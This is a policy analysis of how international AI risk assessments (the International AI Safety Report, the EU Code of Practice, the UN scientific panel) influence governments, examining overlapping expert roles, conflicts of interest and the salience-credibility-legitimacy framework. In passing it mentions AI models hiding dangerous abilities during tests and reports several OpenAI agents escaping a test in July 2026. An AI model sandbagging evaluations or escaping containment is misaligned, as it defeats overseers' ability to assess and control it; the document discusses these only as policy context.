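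Government nominees are supposed to report the findings to their governments, but their access to policymakers varies. According to the UK government, in July 2025 Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser, Israel's was the head of its national plan for AI infrastructure, and Japan's was an executive at Sony. Six of the 33 seats changed hands or fell vacant between the January 2025 edition and the July list, including those of the United States, Australia and Kenya. A new nominee may need months to learn what their predecessor knew.

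### A route or a rival explanation?

A match between the Report and the Code may not show that one influenced the other, because Bengio worked on both. Suppose a researcher finds that AI models can hide a dangerous ability during tests, and another writer summarises the finding in a draft of the Report. If Bengio first reads about it there and then proposes a clause for the Code, the Report has influenced the Code through him. But if he had read the original paper a month earlier and used it in both documents, the Code would contain the same clause even if the Report had never existed, and the published texts would look the same as in the first case.

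Whether an expert carried a finding from the Report into policy depends on what they knew and wanted beforehand, so an investigator could start with what each expert published before joining the Report. Bommasani had argued for more transparency from AI companies before the first full edition came out, so his support for it in California is poor evidence of the Report's influence. It would be better evidence if an expert brought into policy a finding from outside their specialism, particularly one that contradicted something they had written earlier.

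Comparing the Code's working groups gives only modest evidence against the dual-role explanation. The drafters' most important use of the Report was as one of their benchmarks for choosing risks. Samwald's group was responsible for identifying risks, and none of its three leaders had a listed role in the Report. If dual roles were the main route, the Report's clearest influence would probably be on the work of the safeguards group, which Bengio chaired with Privitera as a vice-chair. But all the leaders worked on the same document, and Bengio could easily have suggested the benchmark to Samwald. Samwald's group may also simply have known the Report, as most specialists did by then.

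The Report may also have helped some of these people to get their posts. The biographies that the Commission published when work on the Code began mention the Report for Privitera and Oliver, but not for Bengio, Bommasani or Schaake. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and had little need for another credential. But a leading role in a report backed by 30 governments could have made a real difference to a less famous expert's chances. If so, the Report influenced the Code through the choice of drafters, whether or not they used its findings. Only the officials who selected them could confirm this.

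Haas calls the methods for testing such claims "straightforward but painstaking". They combine process tracing with comparisons between places where the experts were active and places where they were not. Most of this work has yet to be done for AI.

### Why governments appoint the same people

The most obvious advantage is speed. Writing of the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, but the edition came out only on 29 January. In between, the EU published the second draft of the Code. Anyone working on both could use the edition's contents before it was published. Bengio also had to add a last-minute note to the edition, because OpenAI had announced much stronger test results for its o3 model after the writing ended. He could have told the Code's drafters about those results the day OpenAI announced them, but the drafters would then have benefited from his knowledge and not from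 the Report, which did not yet include the results.

The UN panel's remark about the shortage of government specialists suggests that expertise is also scarce. A strict ban on dual roles would have excluded five of the 13 people who led the work on the Code. However, the other eight had no listed role in the January 2025 edition, so the AI Office evidently found qualified people elsewhere.

Continuity is a better argument for having experts hold several posts. Bengio and Bommasani have worked on every edition, while government nominees have changed more often. Someone who remembers why a team rejected an idea in 2024 can save the next team from repeating the discussion. People with several posts can also prevent duplication, for example by steering the Report away from subjects that the UN panel will cover.

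### Conflicts of interest and closed circles

The simplest conflicts of interest involve money. The UN panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. They know things about AI development that few academics do, but their employers could gain or lose from how governments respond to the panel's findings. States can have interests too. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine expressed concern about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

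A dual role creates a conflict of interest even when no money is involved. If a future edition of the Report assessed how well the Code works, Bengio would oversee a judgment on rules he helped write. He might be fair, or even harder on the Code than an outsider would be, but readers could not easily check.

A small circle of experts may also mistake its own interests for the most important questions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They write that these priorities "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they don't doubt. They object that the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers can't tell whether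 the ranking reflects the evidence or the membership.

That is a fair request, though the panel's seven domains do include human rights, culture and the economy. The critics disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The field is so small that people who criticize overlapping posts may have held several themselves.

These experts may also come from a narrow range of countries. Asatani and colleagues found that China, Japan and South Korea have few scientists whom international organisations cite often, which helps explain why those organisations cite research from these countries less than its volume would suggest. Reappointing people who already have influence would preserve that gap. The UN panel's limit of two members per nationality works against this, but the most prominent posts can still go to people who are already well known.

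Overlap also makes agreement less informative. The Report, the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus all warn about losing control of AI, but Bengio chaired the first, co-chairs the second and helped to plan the third. A minister might count them as three independent groups of experts and give their agreement too much weight. Each group has dozens of other members who could have objected, so the agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among three groups with no members in common.

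### The safeguards in use

| Body | Rule | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| The Report | The founding rules call for openness about contributors' interests | Names and affiliations, but no policy posts in the contributor lists |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office chose chairs and vice-chairs partly for their independence, including "absence of financial interests" | Names and short biographies |
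| EU's AI Act Scientific Panel | Members declare their interests and serve renewable two-year terms | Biographies and individual declarations |
| UN panel | Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict | No individual declarations in July 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues |

Of the four, the EU's Scientific Panel gives the public the most information about its members. The UN panel also names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but Tucker and colleagues point out that it gives no amounts or conditions. They compare it with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interest. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

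The Report's outside reviews, recorded dissents and ban on policy recommendations apply to its text, and do not stop contributors from making policy elsewhere. The 2026 edition's contributor list gives Bengio's affiliations as the Université de Montréal, LawZero and Mila, but does not mention that he had recently led a working group on the EU's rules.

Adding policy posts and their dates to that list would take little work and would help readers and anyone tracing the Report's influence. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when members must step aside. Under a similar rule for the Report, Bengio could remain chair but leave the final decision on any passage about the Code to someone who had no part in writing the Code.

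## Why are some assessments taken up and others ignored?

Governments stopped naming the Report in summit declarations even as it grew from an interim edition into two full editions, which suggests that scientific quality alone does not decide what governments take up. Researchers who compared environmental assessments two decades earlier concluded that an audience must also find an assessment relevant to its decisions and fairly produced. That explains much about the AI assessments, but Britain's role is a simpler explanation for the three summit declarations and fits them at least as well. Britain had commissioned the Report, and governments named it when Britain was co-hosting the summit but not afterwards.

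### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

When Clark, Mitchell and Cash studied assessments of climate change, biodiversity, acid rain and water, they at first expected an assessment's content and its links with the people who used it to explain most of its influence. They were especially interested in how it became credible. After their early cases, they concluded that credibility was only one of three things that mattered (*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, 2006).

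Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a working paper from the same line of research, define all three:

- **Salience** is "the relevance of information for an actor's decision choices". A farmer needs to know when the rain will come, not just how much will fall. Information also loses salience if it arrives too early or too late.
- **Credibility** is whether someone perceives information as "meeting standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy". Few officials can check the science themselves, so they often go by who took part, or by whether the organisation has been right before.
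- **Legitimacy** is whether someone perceives the process as "unbiased and meeting standards of political and procedural fairness". In the early years of the IPCC, for example, participants from developing countries questioned the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

An assessment's influence depends on how people judge it, so the same document can be taken up by one audience and ignored by another. Cash and colleagues imagine a state government's survey of an underground water supply. State officials believe it because the best geologists in the state wrote it and others reviewed it, but local landowners don't, because they think the geologists don't understand conditions on their land. People are also more inclined to trust information that others already trust.

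The researchers mainly argue that an assessment must reach some minimum on all three qualities with a given audience to have influence, and that even this doesn't guarantee it. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the best-known statement of the idea, makes the weaker claim that efforts to use science are "more likely to be effective" if they strengthen all three together.

### A failure and a success

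The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed for lack of salience. It was intended mainly for governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. According to Cash and colleagues, those governments had little interest in the questions the scientists chose to answer, and largely ignored the assessment.

The Pacific ENSO Applications Center did much better. Several American agencies and universities set it up in 1994 to forecast how El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall, would affect Hawaii, Guam and other islands. Its staff met regularly with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and people in the fishing industry to find out what they needed to know. They also fed local rain and stream measurements into the large climate models, so that forecasts could distinguish one side of an island from the other.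 Users trusted forecasts based partly on their own data, and thought the process was fair because it included everyone affected.

In southern Africa, where no comparable body linked forecasters with users, farmers got forecasts late and often didn't know how to interpret them. This is only suggestive evidence that such a body helps, because many of those farmers may also have lacked the means to act on a forecast.

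The California working group used the Report, an international summary not written for California, to answer a question the governor had asked. The Pacific centre played roughly the same role for climate models. This may be why the Report had a clearer influence in Sacramento than on the declarations of world leaders. Clark and colleagues suspected, from only one or two cases, that it is especially hard for assessments to stay salient, credible and legitimate when they move from the global level to the local. Working through an intermediary with local standing seems to be one way to overcome this.

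The best-known success in their book, a 1985 assessment at Villach in Austria, is weaker evidence for the framework. It transformed the international debate on climate change, which earlier assessments had failed to do. But Clark and colleagues report that Wendy Torrance, who wrote the chapter on it, linked the difference largely to changes in the political context, not in the assessments. Stacy VanDeveer reached the same conclusion about acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe. Liliana Andonova, however, traced the different responses of Poland and Bulgaria to how the assessments they received had been carried out. So some of the researchers' own cases point to the qualities of an assessment, and others to the politics around it.

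### Trade-offs

Strengthening one of the three qualities can weaken another. When officials help choose the questions, the answers are more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Excluding officials protects the scientists' reputation, but the scientists may then answer questions that don't matter to officials.

Wider participation also takes time. The IPCC needs 195 governments to approve its summaries for policymakers, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years. That would be too slow for some findings on AI. Even at the slowest rate the UN panel cited, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every seven months. Over a six-year cycle, that would be about ten doublings, or a more than thousandfold increase.

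Because governments have no veto over the Report, readers can more easily believe that no ministry weakened its warnings. But governments that never had to approve the text can also ignore it without contradicting themselves. IPCC delegates, who can spend hours arguing over a paragraph, are committed to the version they approve.

The ban on policy advice may ease this problem. *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments* (Haas, 2017) argues that assessments that examine solutions depend on legitimacy for their influence. If so, a Report that told governments which law to pass would need a much stronger claim to represent all of them than one that describes how well safeguards work. But a Report that gave such advice would also be more useful to a minister who has to choose a law.

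### The case for two separate assessments

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that no single body could be fast, rigorous, inclusive and politically accepted at once, and recommends two assessments with different strengths. It draws on a July 2024 expert workshop, held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group, on what should follow the interim edition.

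The UN would run the slower of the two assessments. Scientists and governments would write it together over several years, as in the IPCC, and it would cover benefits as well as a wide range of risks. Negotiating it would be part of its value, because the officials who take part also work on AI policy elsewhere. The other assessment would appear at least once a year, cover only the risks of the most advanced AI, and leave editorial control with independent scientists. The two would share some advisers or staff, but neither would have to wait for the other or agree with it.

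The independent scientific assessment would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates and didn't recommend the UN, because having it run both assessments could compromise the scientific one's independence.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
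| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues rated no candidate "strong" on everything. They rated only the network of safety institutes "strong" for resisting disputes, though they advised caution because the institutes are government bodies. That rating now looks generous, because the network has since dropped "safety" from its name and its American member has said it will use the network to promote American interests.

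Governments have adopted about half of this design. There are two assessments, the Report has narrowed its scope to emerging risks, and Bengio is a chair of both, which is an unusually strong form of the shared staffing that Pouget and colleagues suggested. But the Report still has no permanent host, and the UN chose a panel of independent scientists, who finished a preliminary report within months, over a slow process in which governments help write the text.

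Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which the panel's process resembles, could dilute the content on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The concern about dilution looks wrong so far, since the panel gave the most advanced AI so much prominence that Tucker and colleagues complained. They may prove right about legitimacy, because only one of the first five national leaders to speak when the panel presented its report in Geneva mentioned it.

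### The proposal to use NeurIPS

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, get scientists to agree on what the evidence means for policy, which neither assessment does. Bommasani treats this as a separate job from producing the evidence or summarising it. He thinks the Report, to which he has contributed, is the best summary available and should stay a summary.

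He would borrow procedures from the IPCC, whose working groups reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and can describe the competing interpretations. Something similar could help with AI, where "experts disagree" may mean anything from one sceptic to an even split.

Pouget and colleagues want several assessment efforts at once because each can do what the others can't, while Bommasani warns that parallel attempts at consensus may fragment opinion. Both could be right, since two summaries can cover more material than one, but two rival statements of what scientists agree on would let each government choose the one it prefers.

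Bommasani's argument is weakest in how it treats the audience. He judges the legitimacy of a consensus process by whether the participants are scientists and whether scientists can easily join. If AI researchers find the process convincing, he writes, "this will likely be convincing to the world, and policymakers in particular". Cash and colleagues would expect that policymakers may not be convinced, because different audiences judge legitimacy by different standards. A health minister in a poor country may accept that the participants are excellent researchers and still ask who decided what they should discuss. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends on funding from AI companies and thinks it can manage the conflict of interest much as it does when reviewing papers, but a company has far more to gain from a favourable consensus on regulation than from a favourable review.

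### What the framework predicts for the AI summits

Governments mentioned the Report less as it grew longer and gained authors. This is decent evidence that credibility alone is not enough for an assessment to be taken up. It is not proof, because diplomats do not necessarily find a longer document with more authors more credible, and nobody measured how credible the delegates found each edition.

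Salience is a better explanation, because the Seoul summit was partly about the safety of advanced AI, while safety was a small item on the broader agendas in Paris and New Delhi. But salience doesn't explain why the Paris signatories didn't mention the Report on the environment or intellectual property either. Late publication doesn't explain the difference, since the interim edition also came out shortly before the Seoul summit and ministers still named it.

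Salience fits the cases better if it means that readers had a decision to make, rather than that the assessment covered their subject. The people drafting the EU's Code of Practice had to choose which risks companies must examine, and California's legislative staff had to advise on whether the evidence justified a bill. Both used the Report. Leaders who sign a broad declaration of shared aims seldom have to decide anything that depends on a scientific finding. However, technical documents also cite sources more often than declarations do, which may explain some of the difference.

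Legitimacy explains some of these cases better than others. All ten countries that promised in Seoul to use such assessments had attended the Bletchley summit, where the Report began, so they had reason to think the process fair. In Paris, a wider group of governments mentioned the UN panel, which had no members or findings, but not the Report, which had just come out in a full edition. A body that belongs to every UN member was easier for them to support, and they can't have preferred the panel for its science. Most of the 90 countries at New Delhi had no representative on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, which could explain why the Report wasn't mentioned there. But the UN panel wasn't mentioned either, although the General Assembly had created it by consensus six months earlier.

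The number of signatories may matter as much as any of this. Suppose each government would accept a sentence naming the Report with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is then:

- for the 11 signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent: 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57
- for the 28 behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement: 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24
- for the 92 endorsers in New Delhi: 0.95⁹², or about 0.01

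The 0.95 is invented, and the real chance would fall less steeply because governments watch one another. Still, an assessment that almost every government accepts could easily drop out of a text that needs them all to agree. Declarations gain legitimacy from being inclusive, but this also makes them a poor place to look for an assessment's influence.

### Rival explanations

The table compares how well each explanation fits the three summits. A good fit with all three is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems, because the host, the theme and the American president all changed between Seoul and Paris.

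| Explanation | Seoul 2024: Report named | Paris 2025: only the UN panel named | New Delhi 2026: neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility alone | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Salience | Fits | Fits, except on the environment and intellectual property | Fits |
| Legitimacy | Fits | Fits | Fits the Report but not the UN panel |
| Host's agenda | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Great-power interests | Fits if American support was enough | Fits poorly | Fits |
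| Industrial policy | Doesn't explain the mention | Fits the Report | Fits |
| Agent incidents of 2026 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

One explanation is that summits take up an assessment when it suits the host's agenda. Britain commissioned the Report and co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. France and India had not commissioned it and wanted to use their summits to talk about investment, access and development. This explanation fits all three summits using only one fact about each. But hosts don't control everything, since the Paris statement also lost its reference to a project that French and Indian officials had led themselves.

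The host's agenda and salience overlap as explanations, because the host can affect how salient a report is. A host that puts jobs and energy at the top of the programme makes a report on dangerous capabilities less relevant to everyone who attends. But the host can also matter apart from salience. A host might promote the Report because it funded the work, even at a summit where the findings had little bearing on the programme.

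**Great-power interests.** Clark and colleagues describe a sceptical school in international relations whose members expect governments to distrust scientific information that other governments produce. On this view, powerful states use assessments to manipulate weaker ones, and research has little independent effect when security or money is at stake, as both are with AI.

American policy did change. Bommasani contrasts Vance's speech in Paris with one by Vice President Kamala Harris at the 2023 summit, where she said the United States would "consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk". New Delhi fits the sceptics' view well, because the United States and China both endorsed that declaration, and a text acceptable to both named no assessment. Paris fits it less well, because the signatories kept the reference to the UN panel even though Americans had reportedly objected to mentioning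 the United Nations, and the Americans didn't sign. The United States also could not stop the panel. Bommasani thought in 2025 that its role might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at the UN that September, but the General Assembly appointed its members five months later.

**Industrial policy.** A government that is courting AI investors may not want to draw attention to a document about risks. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues predicted that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology, including China and France. Six months later, the summit in France left out the Report. Because the prediction came first, it is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the result afterward.

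Britain wanted AI investment as much as France did and published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, but it kept paying for the Report's secretariat. Industrial ambitions evidently don't prevent a government from supporting an assessment. They may only make the government less likely to mention the assessment at an event meant for investors.

**Shocks.** Clark and colleagues note that policymakers often look for experts after crises such as oil spills, which show them how little they know. The escape of several OpenAI agents from a test in July 2026 was a shock of this kind. It came after all three declarations, so it can't explain anything about them. If shocks drive uptake, we would expect governments to have turned to the assessments since then.

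Policymakers have at least turned to experts. The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, and Bengio briefed a meeting of the Security Council. But in arguing for action in Britain, a parliamentary committee cited the incidents themselves, and the prime minister quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute. Clark and colleagues tentatively suggested that an assessment's influence depends on the competing information its audience can get. That fits Britain, where ministers can ask their own institute. Governments without one may rely more on the assessments after a shock.

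### How the UN panel fares

The framework predicts that the UN panel should do better than the Report among governments that had no part in the Report, because the General Assembly appointed the panel's members and the panel covers development and access to computing power. Its credibility is more open to question, given Tucker and colleagues' complaints about how little it discloses.

The early results don't settle much. The panel's prominent place in Geneva suggests that its official standing helped. But governments there weren't negotiating a text, so even an assessment with all three qualities could not have got a finding adopted. American opposition also shows that legitimacy depends on the audience. Most members thought the way of choosing scientists was fair, but the United States wanted it put to a vote.

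### Criticisms of the framework

The most damaging criticism is that someone can judge the three qualities after learning the outcome. If governments ignored an assessment, a determined investigator will find a quality on which it fell short. Cash and colleagues make this easy because they say that each quality has a minimum level but not where it lies. Since meeting all three minimums doesn't guarantee influence, the failure of an excellent assessment wouldn't count against the theory either. The only evidence against it would be an assessment that was influential even though its audience had judged it irrelevant, unsound or unfair beforehand.

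Clark and colleagues said they aimed to explore propositions and left testing hypotheses to later researchers. They also widened their definition of influence during the work. At first they looked for policies and behaviour that would have been different without the assessment. Later they also counted changes in who takes part in an issue, what they believe and how they frame it. The wider definition captures slow effects, but it also makes it easier to find some influence in almost any case.

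The concepts also overlap. *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* (Heink, Marquard et al., 2015) calls them "hazy" and says they have a variety of meanings. The proposal for NeurIPS shows the overlap, because Bommasani defines a credible consensus partly as one that comes from a legitimate process. If officials judge the science by who took part, adding experts from Africa could raise both credibility and legitimacy, and there would be no way to tell which one changed a minister's mind. Cash and colleagues say that involving decision-makers can either raise or lower credibility, but their framework has no rule for when each happens, so it is compatible with both.

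Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, interviewed more than 70 policymakers who dealt with urban water. They found that credibility, relevance and legitimacy were a poor guide to what the policymakers cared about. Credibility and legitimacy had much lower priority than the CRELE framework would suggest. Dunn and Laing proposed four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility.

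These criteria fit some of the AI evidence fairly well. China's former ambassador to London reportedly complained that the Report was too long to read, and the AI Security Institute's letter reached the prime minister the day before he needed it. Interviews, though, show only what policymakers notice, and people may not notice a quality they take for granted. A water official choosing among familiar local engineers has little reason to worry about legitimacy, but a diplomat has more reason to do so when reading a report commissioned by a foreign government.

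Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied that evidence of this kind shouldn't by itself decide a framework's worth. He accepted that the original is flawed and ambiguous, but thought it at least points to the right priorities for using evidence, and that the alternative would bring its own dangers. He has a point, since a short, timely and convenient report could score well on most of Dunn and Laing's list even if it were wrong. But his argument defends the three qualities as a standard for how officials *should* use science, and doesn't show that they explain how officials do use it, which is the question here.

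Others have tried to repair the framework. *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy* (Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues, 2015) adds a fourth quality, iterativity, to draw attention to how relations between science and policy develop over time. This matters for a series like the Report, whose readers may judge a new edition by how the last one turned out. In *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge*, Cash and Belloy (2020) tentatively conclude that the original framework still works in a "post-truth world". Cash helped create the framework, so his verdict is not independent.

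The framework's neglect of power is harder to repair. A survey could show that delegates consider a process fair, but not who had the power to decide what counts as fair. Miller's *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies* treats global environmental assessments as part of a struggle over how the world is governed, and warns that presenting science in one unified framework too often excludes voices from global decisions. Britain alone set the Report's rules, and the first edition was about the most advanced models, which very few countries build. A government might accept those terms because it thinks they are fair or because no other assessment is available, and the framework used to judge assessments would record the same judgment in both cases.

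### Which observations would separate the explanations?

The simplest improvement would be to measure the three qualities before the outcome. Researchers could ask delegations to the New York session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, how relevant, sound and fair they find each assessment, and later check which findings the delegates used. If the ratings don't predict use, that would be evidence against the framework. The same survey could include Dunn and Laing's four criteria, to test which list better predicts use.

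Comparing how much policymakers use different findings from the same edition would isolate the effect of salience. All the findings in an edition share a chair, a review process and a publication date, so legitimacy hardly varies among them. If a labour ministry uses the passage on jobs and ignores the one on bioweapons, legitimacy can't explain the difference. The strength of the evidence varies between findings, but the Report usually states it, so researchers can take it into account.

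To test whether the legitimacy of an assessment's process affects its uptake, we need to compare how governments cite the same finding when it appears in two assessments. The Report and the UN panel both warn that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. If governments with no nominee on the Report's panel cite the UN panel for this warning, while other governments cite either, legitimacy probably matters. If all of them cite whichever document is more recent, timing matters more.

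Drafting records from Paris and New Delhi would be the best evidence about the politics. If the host's agenda kept the Report out, the records would show that no draft mentioned it, because the officials who wrote the outline had no interest in it. If great-power interests kept it out, they would show that someone proposed a sentence about the Report and the United States or China struck it out. Objections from countries outside the process would point to concerns about legitimacy. The only earlier drafts compared so far date from the last days before each summit, too late to tell which explanation is right.

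The Geneva summit in June 2027 will test whether an assessment's uptake depends on who sponsors it. Switzerland did not commission the Report, but it resolved in Seoul to support future editions. If the Geneva text names the Report, British sponsorship was not essential. If it names only the UN panel, that would again suggest that governments prefer an assessment that belongs to all of them, although Switzerland also has an interest in promoting Geneva as a centre of UN diplomacy. The agent incidents could make delegates more receptive to both assessments, so an investigator would have to check whether the drafters cite the assessments' findings or only the incidents.
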